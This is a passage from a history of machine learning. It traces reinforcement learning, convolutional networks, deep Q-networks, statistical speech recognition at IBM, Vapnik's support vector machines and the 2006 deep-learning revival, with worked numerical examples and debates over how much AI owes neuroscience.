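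Dayan, who had worked with Watkins, recognised the match while at the Salk Institute in California, according to the British Neuroscience Association. Read Montague recalls that journals rejected the group's first paper on primates seven times before it appeared in 1996, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports. The match is limited because few of the cells responded to signs of something unpleasant, although the mathematics treats punishment as negative reward. The model also requires the brain to track how long ago the light came on, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how it does so.

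### Reinforcement learning in 2026

In March 2025 ACM, the main professional society for computing, gave Barto and Sutton its 2024 Turing Award for developing the "conceptual and algorithmic foundations" of reinforcement learning (ACM, 2025). By then AI companies were training language models with it, at first using rewards based on human ratings. In 2026 it is a standard way to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and agents, which use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks.

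In a typical set-up, the model tries the same mathematics or programming problem several times, and a program checks the results. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so the successes score 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed attempts less likely.

This procedure takes its formulation of the problem from reinforcement learning but does not need Q-learning or a table of values. Its basic form comes from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams, the third author of the backpropagation paper in *Nature*. Some versions also train a second network to predict the reward, like the critic of 1983. Language models avoid much of the difficulty with exploration that Watkins describes, because they have already learned from a vast amount of human writing and their first attempts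 are usually sensible.

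## How much neuroscience gave to convolutional networks and deep reinforcement learning

People who say that machine learning owes a great deal to brain research often cite the convolutional network, a design for recognising images, and the deep Q-network, in which DeepMind combined Q-learning with a convolutional network in 2013. Kuzovkin (2020) reviews this history in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* and writes of the "enormous impact" of neuroscience on the field.

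Neuroscience could have helped engineers by giving them a mechanism to copy or a reason to persist with an approach that was not yet working. Engineers might also have built something for other reasons and noticed later that the brain does something similar, in which case neuroscience deserves no credit for the invention. Researchers often use "inspired by" for all three cases, and telling them apart requires looking at the systems part by part.

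### What a convolution does

If every unit in a network connects to every pixel, the network needs very many weights and must learn to recognise a shape separately in each position. In a convolutional network, each unit connects to only a small patch of the image, its local receptive field. Units connected to different patches share weights, so they detect the same feature, and together they form a feature map. A pooling layer then merges neighbouring units of the map, which discards some detail about where the feature was.

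Suppose a 5 by 5 image is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. The shared weights cover a 2 by 2 patch of pixels, with −1 in the left column and 1 in the right. The weighted sum is 0 on a patch of even brightness and 2 on a patch that straddles the edge. Sliding the patch over all 16 positions gives a 4 by 4 feature map. Pooling then averages each 2 by 2 block of the map. Every row of the image is the same, so the table shows one row at each stage.

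| | Original image | Edge one pixel further right | Edge one pixel further left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Feature map | 0 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 2 | 0 2 0 0 |
| After pooling | 0 1 | 0 1 | 1 0 |

If the edge moves right, the response moves within its block and the pooled result stays the same, but if the edge moves left, the response crosses into another block and the result changes. One round of pooling therefore gives only a little tolerance to shifts, and several rounds give more.

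Even in this small example, connecting each of the 16 units to all 25 pixels would take 400 weights. Local receptive fields reduce this to 64, and weight sharing reduces it to 4.

### From the cat's cortex to the neocognitron

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single nerve cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing them patterns of light. In 1959 they described simple cells, each of which responds to light in one small part of the visual field, often a bar or edge at a particular angle. They later described complex cells, which keep responding when the pattern shifts slightly, and proposed that each complex cell receives signals from a group of simple cells.

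Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a network on this plan. In *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), he hoped that a working model would give a clue to how the brain recognises patterns, which he thought physiological experiments alone could hardly reveal. His network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells, modelled on simple and complex cells respectively. An S-cell detects a feature in a small area. A C-cell responds strongly if at least one of a group of neighbouring S-cells does, so it keeps responding when the feature moves slightly.

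Fukushima copied local receptive fields and a form of pooling from the cat's visual cortex. He knew the picture he was copying was simplified, since some complex cells receive signals that bypass the simple cells. He also added higher stages that Hubel and Wiesel had not described.

Shared weights have a different origin. Fukushima's earlier network, the cognitron, treated a familiar pattern in a new position as a new pattern. Most machines that read printed characters had a similar problem and had to move each character to a standard position first. Fukushima solved the problem by assuming that all the S-cells in a group have identical connections, shifted in position. He called this a hypothesis and admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses develop this way. As indirect support, he noted that fish and amphibians regrow the connections between eye and brain in an orderly layout.

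Samuel Gershman, who studies both brains and learning algorithms, thinks the evidence was already against shared weights. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), he points out that the simple cells in the 1959 study varied in shape and had receptive fields ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across. This variety alone does not refute weight sharing, because a convolutional network has many feature maps and each can have a different pattern of weights. A 1974 study by Hubel and Wiesel, which Fukushima did not cite, is stronger evidence against shared weights. It showed that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze, whereas the units in a feature map all have fields of the same size.

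The neocognitron learned without being given the correct answers. For each image, the program found the S-cells that responded most strongly, strengthened their connections from active inputs, and made the same change to the other S-cells in their groups. Fukushima showed it the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, on a grid of 16 by 16 inputs. Each digit then activated its own cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared and despite some distortion. The network could also learn all ten digits, but its success depended critically on small differences in its parameters and in how he presented the digits. He suspected that it needed more groups of cells, but his computer lacked the memory to test this.

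Fukushima was an outsider to AI by training and employment. He is harder to classify by where he published, since the main paper appeared in *Biological Cybernetics* but he had presented an early version at AI's main international conference, in Tokyo in 1979.

### LeCun's network of 1989

Yann LeCun belonged to the small community that trained neural networks with backpropagation, and by 1989 he was at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. There he, Boser and colleagues wrote *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, which described a network that read digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Its first layer had four feature maps, each with 576 units that shared just 26 weights, 25 for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and one for a constant. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights.

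Training took about three days on a workstation. The network misread 3.4 per cent of 2,707 test digits, and every digit it misread was handwritten. When the most doubtful 9 per cent of the handwritten digits were set aside, it misread about 1 per cent of the rest.

LeCun's group argued from geometry and statistics that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others, and that a network with fewer free weights is more likely to do well on new examples. They credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, and their reference list contains no study of a real brain. They called their alternating layers "reminiscent of" the neocognitron, but said backpropagation suited the task better than Fukushima's unsupervised learning. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) later traced the idea of local receptive fields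 to the perceptron and dated it to almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's discovery.

| Feature | Cat's visual cortex | Neocognitron, 1980 | LeCun's network, 1989 | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local receptive fields | Simple cells | S-cells | 5 by 5 patches | Biology |
| Pooling | Complex cells | C-cells | Averaging blocks of four units | Biology |
| Shared weights | Contradicted by later recordings | Assumed | Used to reduce free weights | Engineering convenience |
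| Learning rule | Unknown | Strengthen the strongest responders | Backpropagation | Neither |

Training by gradients probably made the largest practical difference, and it came from people in control theory and numerical analysis and from the psychologists in San Diego, none of whom had been studying the visual cortex. Fukushima had to work carefully to get his network to recognize ten clean digits, while LeCun's network learned from the handwriting of thousands of people, though LeCun's group also had faster computers and far more examples. Convolutional networks became the dominant approach to image recognition after one called AlexNet won a major competition in 2012.

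### How the deep Q-network learns

Watkins's Q-learning stores a separate value for each action in each state, which is impossible when the states are pictures because there are too many possible pictures. A deep Q-network estimates the values with a convolutional network instead. DeepMind's version took in four recent frames from an Atari video game, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and output one value for each joystick action.

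Combining the two methods directly tends to fail. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on a long run of them pushes the weights in one direction, and the network can lose what it learned in other parts of the game. Experience replay prevents this by storing every step the program takes (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) and training on steps drawn at random from that store. The program can also reuse each step in many updates.

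The second difficulty is that the network supplies its own targets. Suppose it values the present frame at 5.0 and the next at 5.2, there is no reward, and γ, the discount on later rewards, is 0.99. The target is 0.99 × 5.2 = 5.148, so the estimate is 0.148 too low. An update raises the estimate to 5.1. But the next frame looks almost the same, so its value also rises, to 5.3, and the target moves to 5.247. The gap is still 0.147. The target network, an older copy of the weights, solves this by holding the target at 5.148, so the update cuts the gap to 0.048. After a set number of updates, the program refreshes the copy. The loss for each stored step is

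(r + γ × [largest Q in s′, from the old copy] − Q(s, a))²

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested this program on 49 Atari games, using the same design and settings for each. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games, and on 29 it reached more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score. It did badly on games that need long-range planning, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Removing replay, the target network or the convolutional layers lowered the scores.

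### Replay in the hippocampus and in Lin's robots

Mnih and colleagues gave the target network a purely practical justification, but called experience replay "biologically inspired", referring to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the animal explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Mnih and colleagues suggested that such replay might help a brain update its estimates of value.

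The engineering work on replay came first. Long-Ji Lin had tested replay by 1992 as one of three ways to shorten trial and error, according to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021). The other two were planning with a learned model and learning from a teacher. Lin's 1993 report on the work was about robots.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DeepMind's first account of the program, introduced replay as a known technique, cited Lin, and gave practical reasons for using it. The biological description first appeared in the *Nature* paper, which added Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran as authors. Both had done research on the hippocampus. The paper lists Hassabis among those who conceived the project, so knowledge of the brain may have encouraged the team to try Lin's technique, but it was not the source of the technique. Judging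 by the published record, the hippocampus is mostly an explanation added afterwards.

One of the neuroscience papers that Mnih and colleagues cite for replay drew on artificial neural networks. In that 1995 paper, McNaughton, Randall O'Reilly and Rumelhart's former collaborator McClelland argued that the hippocampus stores new experiences and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. Their evidence was partly that artificial neural networks can lose old knowledge when they train only on new examples.

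Mnih and colleagues also proposed replaying important events more often, as the hippocampus seems to. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) did this by favouring steps with a large temporal-difference error, and beat random replay on 41 of 49 games. This idea also had an engineering precedent, a 1993 method called prioritized sweeping, which the *Nature* paper cites alongside the biology.

DeepMind's researchers were insiders in that they worked and published in machine learning, though Hassabis's doctorate was in neuroscience. The company's founders saw building intelligent machines and understanding the brain as one project.

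### The dispute over the debt

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which Hassabis, Kumaran and two other neuroscientists published two years after the Atari paper, makes the general case for studying the brain. They argue that the human brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. They expect neuroscience to suggest new algorithms and to support existing ones, because finding a known algorithm in the brain is a reason to keep working on that algorithm.

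In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and many colleagues, LeCun among them, went further, calling neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. They asked for more investment in basic research that combines the two fields, which they called NeuroAI, so they had a motive to rate neuroscience's past contribution highly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* reports that an earlier version set off an argument among researchers, partly about how much AI had taken from neuroscience and partly about how much it should take in future. These are separate questions, since neuroscience might have given little so far and still have much to offer.

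Gershman concludes that AI researchers were only loosely inspired by the brain and that ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction". He argues that researchers cannot find a principle in recordings of nerve cells unless they already have a theory to look for. Neuroscientists, for example, took information theory from engineering and models of memory from statistical physics.

Gershman applies the same test to temporal-difference learning. Sutton and Barto published on animal conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same data, but only the 1990 account contains the temporal-difference method. He reasons that if the data had strongly inspired the method, it would have appeared in 1981. This shows that the data were not enough to produce the method, but the problem that Sutton and Barto spent those years trying to solve could still have come from the data.

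Gershman accepts that agreement with the brain is a good sign for an engineer's algorithm, which is close to Hassabis and colleagues' view that neuroscience can support existing algorithms. They differ mainly over where algorithms come from. On that question, the history of convolutional networks and deep reinforcement learning mostly favours Gershman, with the important exception of local receptive fields and pooling, which Fukushima took from physiology.

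But his test looks for particular mechanisms, so it gives neuroscience little credit for encouraging persistence. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards observes that symbolic AI was more successful at first and that the brain-inspired approach now dominates. That change required people to keep working on the brain-inspired approach while it was losing, as Hinton did through the 1970s. The fact that brains learn with networks of simple cells was a reason to think that machines could too. But the same reason encouraged people to persist with brain-based designs that never became dominant, so we can't cite it as evidence of good guidance without also counting those failures.

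### Measuring the exchange

Recent studies of publications mostly measure what neuroscience takes from AI. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, collected 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020 and found AI terms in the titles or abstracts of 26,374, about 3 per cent. The AI work was concentrated in research on neurodegenerative diseases, and tools developed in one subfield rarely spread to others. Across all the sciences, *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that almost 75 per cent of papers based on AI cite at least one work from computer science.

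Another count gives a rough comparison of the two directions. *A bibliometric analysis of studies on artificial intelligence in neuroscience* lists 715 citations for the 2017 article by Hassabis and colleagues, and 740 for an article that goes from AI to neuroscience, using deep networks to understand the sensory cortex.

None of these figures shows how many ideas machine learning took from the brain. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) says that the flow of ideas from neuroscience has diminished in recent years, as developers have relied on more computing power and data, but it does not measure the decline. Citations would be a poor measure. LeCun's 1989 paper cites no physiology, although two of its main features had appeared in Fukushima's model of the cat's cortex, while the *Nature* paper has several such citations for a technique that Lin had already tested.

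## The turn to statistics in the 1990s

When Langley launched the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986, most people in the field wrote programs that learned symbolic rules. By 2000, most of the field fitted probability models or other functions to data and judged a method by its error rate on examples it had not seen. Much of the mathematics came from outside the field, especially from information theorists at IBM and researchers at a control institute in Moscow.

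### Speech and translation at IBM

Frederick Jelinek, who led the IBM group, earned his doctorate at MIT in information theory, Shannon's mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. As Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, he wanted to switch to linguistics after sitting in on Noam Chomsky's lectures, but his supervisor made him finish his doctorate first. A linguist at Cornell then promised to work with him but had turned to composing operas by the time Jelinek arrived.

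In 1972 Jelinek went to IBM for a summer and ended up running its new speech recognition group. IBM feared that its customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and recognising speech would need much more. Only four of the group's members knew anything about speech. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written their theses on information theory, and their colleague Robert Mercer was a physicist.

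They treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker has some words W in mind, speaking and recording garble them into a sound A, and the recogniser must work out the likeliest original. By the rules of probability, this is the W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. Suppose a speaker says "send the mail" so unclearly that the sound fits "nail" four times as well as "mail".

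| Words | Probability of the sound, given the words | Probability of the last word after "send the" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| send the mail | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.0018 |
| send the nail | 0.2 | 0.00003 | 0.000006 |

"Mail" wins by a factor of about 300, because people rarely ask anyone to send a nail.

IBM modeled the sound with hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a chain of hidden states, roughly its successive sounds. Every hundredth of a second, the chain stays in its current state or moves on, with fixed probabilities, and outputs one of 200 sound labels. The program estimates the probabilities from recordings.

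To model the words, the group tried to build a grammar. One of its linguists, Stan Petrick, offered to "just make a little grammar" but never produced one. The group instead used trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it. If the training text contains "send the" 500 times, followed by "mail" 30 times and never by "nail", the frequencies are 0.06 and 0. A probability of 0 would stop the recogniser from ever producing "send the nail". The group therefore smoothed the probabilities by blending three frequencies, with weights of, say, 0.6 for the word after "send the", 0.3 for the word after "the" and 0.1 for the word anywhere. If "nail" follows "the" once in 10,000 times and makes up one word in 50,000 overall, its probability is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.00002, or about 0.00003.

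Smoothing also weakens a famous objection, because a smoothed model can give different probabilities to two sentences that are absent from its training data. Chomsky had argued in 1957 that no statistical model could tell the grammatical "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, because both were equally unlikely ever to have occurred. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman 2010), an obituary by a linguist who knew him, credits this argument with turning the field away from word statistics.

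In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation, treating a French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel. The examples came from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which were published in both languages. None of the team spoke French when they started. In 1988 a reviewer for the main computational linguistics conference rejected their first results, writing that researchers had dismissed a statistical approach to translation by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science". The reviewer was right that the idea was old. Like learning from reward, it was a revival, and Liberman describes it as a return to the path Shannon had opened in 1948.

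### Tests that a funder set

Speech recognition had a poor reputation with funders. In 1969 John Pierce, a powerful research executive at Bell Laboratories, compared its appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He complained that each project was "an experience, not an experiment", because nobody learned anything definite from it.

DARPA, as ARPA was now called, found an answer to that complaint in the mid-1980s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on 45 interviews and archives, describes how it worked. The agency gave competing teams the same task and a shared score, such as the proportion of words transcribed correctly, and tested their programs on recordings the teams had not seen. The winner got the grant, but everyone had to share their methods. Some researchers said it felt like going back to first grade.

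In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from BBN Technologies, a hidden Markov model, narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The statistical model won clearly the next year, when five more teams competed. This account comes partly from the winning side, since Koch and Peterson's witnesses include John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry.

Common tests favoured statistical methods. A programmer could tune a statistical model directly to the score and improve it with more recordings and faster computers, while people had to write every new rule by hand. Newcomers could also compete without knowing any linguistics. The score was crude, since it counted a trivial word as much as an important one and ignored grammar and meaning. Many rule-writers wanted to explain language, but the contests tested only which approach transcribed more words, which was what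 DARPA was paying for.

The statisticians also helped to create the shared data that researchers used to compare methods. Jelinek's group had long compared its own methods on fixed data, and Liberman traces some of DARPA's efforts to Jelinek's wish to share the cost of collecting text. In 1987 Jelinek asked DARPA to create a large public body of American text, and the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania grew out of that request.

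The contests changed researchers' minds. In the late 1970s Ken Church, then a doctoral student at MIT, repeated a professor's maxim that "if you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake". By the 1980s he was a leading advocate of statistical methods. Bob Moore, a researcher trained in formal grammars, heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure Jelinek's approach could not be useful. He says in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he changed his mind after meeting Jelinek often at DARPA's meetings from about 1989.

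Machine learning proper acquired its own shared data at about the same time. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online, and researchers began to rank methods by their error on the part held back for testing. Statisticians had taught that test data should be locked away and used sparingly, since people who repeatedly check their methods against the same data may end up fitting its quirks. ML researchers instead put their test data online, as *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out, and this worked better than the theory gave reason to expect.

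### Vapnik's theory of learning

From the early 1960s Vladimir Vapnik worked at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, where he and Alexey Chervonenkis studied when a rule that fits its training examples will also work on new ones. Their answer depends on the capacity of the set of rules the learner chooses from. This capacity is now called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, and it is the largest number of points that the rules can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row. Lines cannot split any set of four points in every way, and XOR is one split they cannot make, so the VC dimension of lines in a plane is 3.

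Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the error on new examples is unlikely to exceed the training error by more than an amount that grows with the VC dimension h and shrinks with the number of examples n. In one standard version, with 95 per cent confidence, the amount is

√((h × (ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln 80) / n)

For lines in a plane, this comes to about 0.45 with 100 examples, which is nearly useless, and 0.06 with 10,000. The guarantee is loose because it holds for any source of data, as long as the training and test examples both come from it.

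The theory suggests choosing the rule with the least capacity that still fits. Vapnik did this by finding the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. Take four points, with (1, 1) and (0, 3) in one class and (3, 1) and (4, 3) in the other. The vertical lines x = 1.2 and x = 2 both separate the classes. The first passes 0.2 from (1, 1), so a new example slightly to the right of that point could fall on the wrong side. The second is 1 away from both (1, 1) and (3, 1), and no other separating line has as wide a margin. These two points are the support vectors, and the other two could move further from the line or be removed without changing it.

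XOR needs one more step because no straight line separates its two classes. If the inputs are written as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to class −1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to class +1. Giving each point a third coordinate, the product of the first two, allows a flat plane to separate the classes, because the product is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

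A support vector machine makes such moves without calculating the extra coordinates. It needs only a kernel, which measures the similarity between two points. One kernel multiplies the two points' matching coordinates, adds the products, adds 1 and squares the total. For the XOR points, this gives 9 for a point with itself and 1 for any two different points. To classify a new point, the trained machine multiplies the point's similarity to each support vector by that vector's class and by a weight, then adds the results. Here all four points are support vectors, and each has a weight of 1/8. For (1, 1) the result is (−9 − 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = −1, the correct class.

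Vapnik moved to Bell Laboratories in 1990. Two years later he published this combination of margins and kernels with Isabelle Guyon and Bernhard Boser. Boser had co-written LeCun's 1989 paper on reading postcodes. Support vector machines had the practical advantage that their training problem has a single best solution, whereas gradient descent on a neural network may end in different places on different runs. Koch and Peterson say that the method quickly became popular across the field in the mid-1990s.

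### Allies inside AI, and the statisticians who stayed out

Valiant's theory gave guarantees similar to Vapnik's and also required the learning to be fast. Judea Pearl, an electrical engineer by training and a professor of computer science in Los Angeles, applied probability to reasoning, which was symbolic AI's own subject. His 1988 book set out Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which facts directly influence which others. In a standard example, rain and a sprinkler can both make grass wet. A program should raise its estimate of the chance of rain when it detects wet grass, then lower it after learning that the sprinkler was on. Rules of the form "if the grass is wet, conclude rain" handle this badly.

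Few academic statisticians joined them. The exception was Leo Breiman of the University of California, Berkeley, who developed decision trees at about the same time as Quinlan and later random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, he complained that his colleagues assumed a simple formula had produced their data and then drew conclusions about the formula. The other culture treated the process as unknown and judged a method only by how well it predicted. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture. He was arguing a case, but the sceptical replies published by the eminent statisticians David Cox and Bradley Efron support the general picture. The division persists. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that since 2015 deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole,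 while the first culture's standard tools, linear and logistic regression, have stagnated or fallen behind, though logistic regression remains strong in medicine.

### What happened to neural networks

Hinton told the writer Martin Ford that support vector machines had beaten backpropagation at its best task, recognising handwritten digits, and that the field then lost interest in backpropagation. The researchers at Bell Laboratories left a good record to check this against.

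LeCun, Jackel, Vapnik and colleagues first had to make a fair test. Their 1995 paper, *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, explains that their first digits, written by cooperative friends, were too easy. The US standards institute then ran a competition in which census workers had written the training digits and high school students the test digits. Entrants who expected under 1 per cent error did much worse. Vapnik's theory assumes that training and test data come from the same source, so the group mixed the two sets and produced MNIST, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The error rates below come from the 1995 paper and from LeCun and colleagues' longer comparison of 1998, which supplies both figures for support vector machines.

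| Method | Test error (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.4 |
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer | 1.6 |
| Convolutional network (LeNet 4) | 1.1 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 |
| Larger convolutional network (LeNet 5), with distorted copies of the training digits | 0.9 |
| Support vector machine, with shifted copies | 0.8 |
| Three LeNet 4 networks combined, with distorted copies | 0.7 |

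Hinton's recollection holds for ordinary networks, which made about 50 more mistakes in 10,000 than a support vector machine, but not for convolutional networks, which matched it or did slightly better. The gap between error rates of 0.7 and 0.8 per cent is ten digits, about what chance alone would produce. Still, the support vector machine's result was impressive because its kernel held no information about which pixels were neighbours. It would have done just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

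The theory also made neural networks look suspect. The ordinary network had about 123,300 weights, twice the number of training examples, and LeCun and colleagues called its low error "somewhat of a mystery". They guessed that the error was low because training starts with small weights, which make the network behave like a much simpler one.

In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said that most serious ML researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, although psychologists and companies that detected credit card fraud still used it. He named convolutional networks as the exception. These networks also kept their lead in recognizing digits. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Schmidhuber, reports that one reached a record error rate of 0.4 per cent on MNIST in 2003, during the decade when support vector machines dominated many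 practical applications. But a few good results on one small task did not make up for the difficulty of training other deep networks.

### Invasion, adoption or merger

In speech and translation, outsiders began the change. Jelinek was an outsider to linguistics and AI by training and publication record, and his group went on to beat the methods that linguists had spent two decades building. Insiders such as Church and Moore then adopted the approach. Newcomers also mattered. Half of the most prolific researchers who first published in computational linguistics in 1989 came from speech recognition, and about a third of those stayed after the government contests that had attracted them ended.

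Within machine learning, the turn to statistics is better described as a merger. Vapnik was an outsider until 1990, but his method spread from the laboratory where he and LeCun worked, through papers they wrote together. Pearl was an insider who changed the field's mathematics. Langley had already welcomed numeric methods in 1986, and decision trees survived the change. Machine learning gained ideas but few people from the discipline of statistics.

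In both cases a newcomer could win by getting a lower error rate on shared data, without first persuading the field's leaders that the approach made sense. Werbos had no such test when he took backpropagation to Minsky in the 1970s.

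## The deep learning revival, 2006 to 2012, and the dataset and chips it used

Neural networks returned to the centre of machine learning through a contest on shared data, which was also how statistical methods had won over speech recognition researchers. In October 2012 a University of Toronto team presented AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with far fewer mistakes than any rival program.

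AlexNet combined the work of three groups that had little to do with one another. Neural network researchers supplied the method, a computer vision laboratory supplied more than a million labelled photographs, and Nvidia, which made chips for video games, supplied the computing power.

### A method out of favour

By the late 1990s most ML researchers preferred support vector machines to neural networks. For *La revanche des neurones* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières interviewed three French computer scientists who took part in the revival. One recalled that until 2010 it was almost impossible to publish a paper on neural networks. The main computer vision conference rejected LeCun's papers, and when LeCun visited the researcher's lab, someone had to volunteer to have lunch with him. LeCun insisted that his networks only needed more data.

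Another interviewee remembered hearing the same objection, "It's not convex," for years. A convex problem is like a bowl, where every downhill path leads to the same lowest point. Training a support vector machine is convex, but training a neural network is not, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest point. In 2007, after NeurIPS turned them down, the neural network researchers held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and bused people there. LeCun gave a talk asking who was afraid of non-convex functions, and argued that if a method works without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is inadequate.

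These are recollections from 2018, after neural networks had succeeded, and they may exaggerate the isolation. LeCun's networks were in commercial use by the mid-1990s and at one point read more than 10 per cent of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the third leader of the group, were all professors of computer science. Ilya Sutskever, a student in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s, told Toronto Life that "we were outsiders", but they were insiders by training, employment and publication who worked on an unfashionable subject.

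Cardon and colleagues also counted publications in the Web of Science, a database of academic articles. In February 2018 they searched for terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "Boltzmann machine" and found 106,278 publications on connectionism, the approach based on neural networks. Searching for terms such as "expert system" and "theorem prover", they found 65,522 on symbolic AI. They then compared the cited publications of the two camps from 1935 to 2005, adjusting for the size of the database. Symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionism regained a clear lead in the mid-1990s.

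By this measure, neural networks were ahead in the years when the interviewees struggled to publish. This is possible because the study compares neural networks only with symbolic AI, and neither search includes support vector machines, their main rivals within ML. The study's map of the 100 authors most cited in papers on AI even puts Vapnik on the same side as Hinton and LeCun. The count may also overstate the earlier standing of neural networks, because it includes papers from the boom after 2012, which were likely to cite older work on the subject.

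The group's main funder was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In 2004 it agreed to support a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. The proposal, quoted in Sandusky (2024), *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, was to draw on many disciplines to find out how the brain learns to see, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Besides LeCun and Bengio, CIFAR counts neuroscientists, biologists, physicists and psychologists among the programme's members. The official who recommended the programme was a physician. The programme gave the group somewhere to exchange ideas, and its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

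### Training one layer at a time

Ordinary networks with many layers were hard to train, partly because backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the activation function at every layer. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25. If the weights are near 1, a signal passing back through eight layers shrinks to at most 0.25⁸, or about 0.000015, of its original size, and the first layers hardly learn. Convolutional networks had less of this problem.

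In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to give each layer useful weights before backpropagation began. They used restricted Boltzmann machines, which have one layer of visible units and one of hidden units, with no connections inside either layer. Without those connections, the hidden units do not affect one another, so the program can set all of them in a single step. It learns from each training image as follows:

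1. The hidden units respond to the image.
2. The visible units respond to the hidden units, which produces a rough reconstruction of the image.
3. The hidden units respond to the reconstruction.

Each weight then rises in proportion to how much more strongly its two units were active together in the first step than in the third. An ordinary Boltzmann machine instead has to run freely until it reaches equilibrium. The reconstruction only approximates that, but it is far quicker and works well enough.

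Suppose a hidden unit has weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1 to four pixels, and the image is 1, 1, 0, 0. The unit's sum is 2, so it comes on with probability 0.88. If it does, the reconstructed pixels have probabilities of 0.73, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.27, and given these values the unit comes on with probability 0.72. The first weight rises in proportion to 1 × 0.88 − 0.73 × 0.72, or about 0.36, and the third falls in proportion to 0.27 × 0.72, or about 0.19. Both changes make the network better at reproducing this image.

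Once the first layer can reproduce the images, the program uses that layer's hidden activations as the data for a second machine, and repeats this for each higher layer, all without labels. The program then adds an output layer and trains the whole network with backpropagation on labelled examples. Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov reported in 2006 that a network trained this way misread 1.2 per cent of the MNIST digits, compared with 1.6 per cent when the weights started random and 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine on the same raw images.

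That improvement was about 40 digits in 10,000, but it showed that a deep network could beat the favoured method. The group began to promote its work as "deep learning".

Within about six years, researchers had mostly stopped pretraining image networks layer by layer. Xavier Glorot and Bengio showed in 2010 that earlier networks had started with random weights of the wrong size, and gave a rule for choosing a better size. Rectified units, which turn negative sums into zero, have a slope of 1 whenever they are active, so the error signal shrinks much less. Faster chips and larger labelled datasets removed the remaining need for pretraining. Hinton later gave much the same explanation of why backpropagation had disappointed people in the 1980s. Layer-by-layer pretraining was therefore useful mainly for bringing researchers back to the subject. Today's language models also go through a stage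 called pretraining, but it trains all the layers together with backpropagation.
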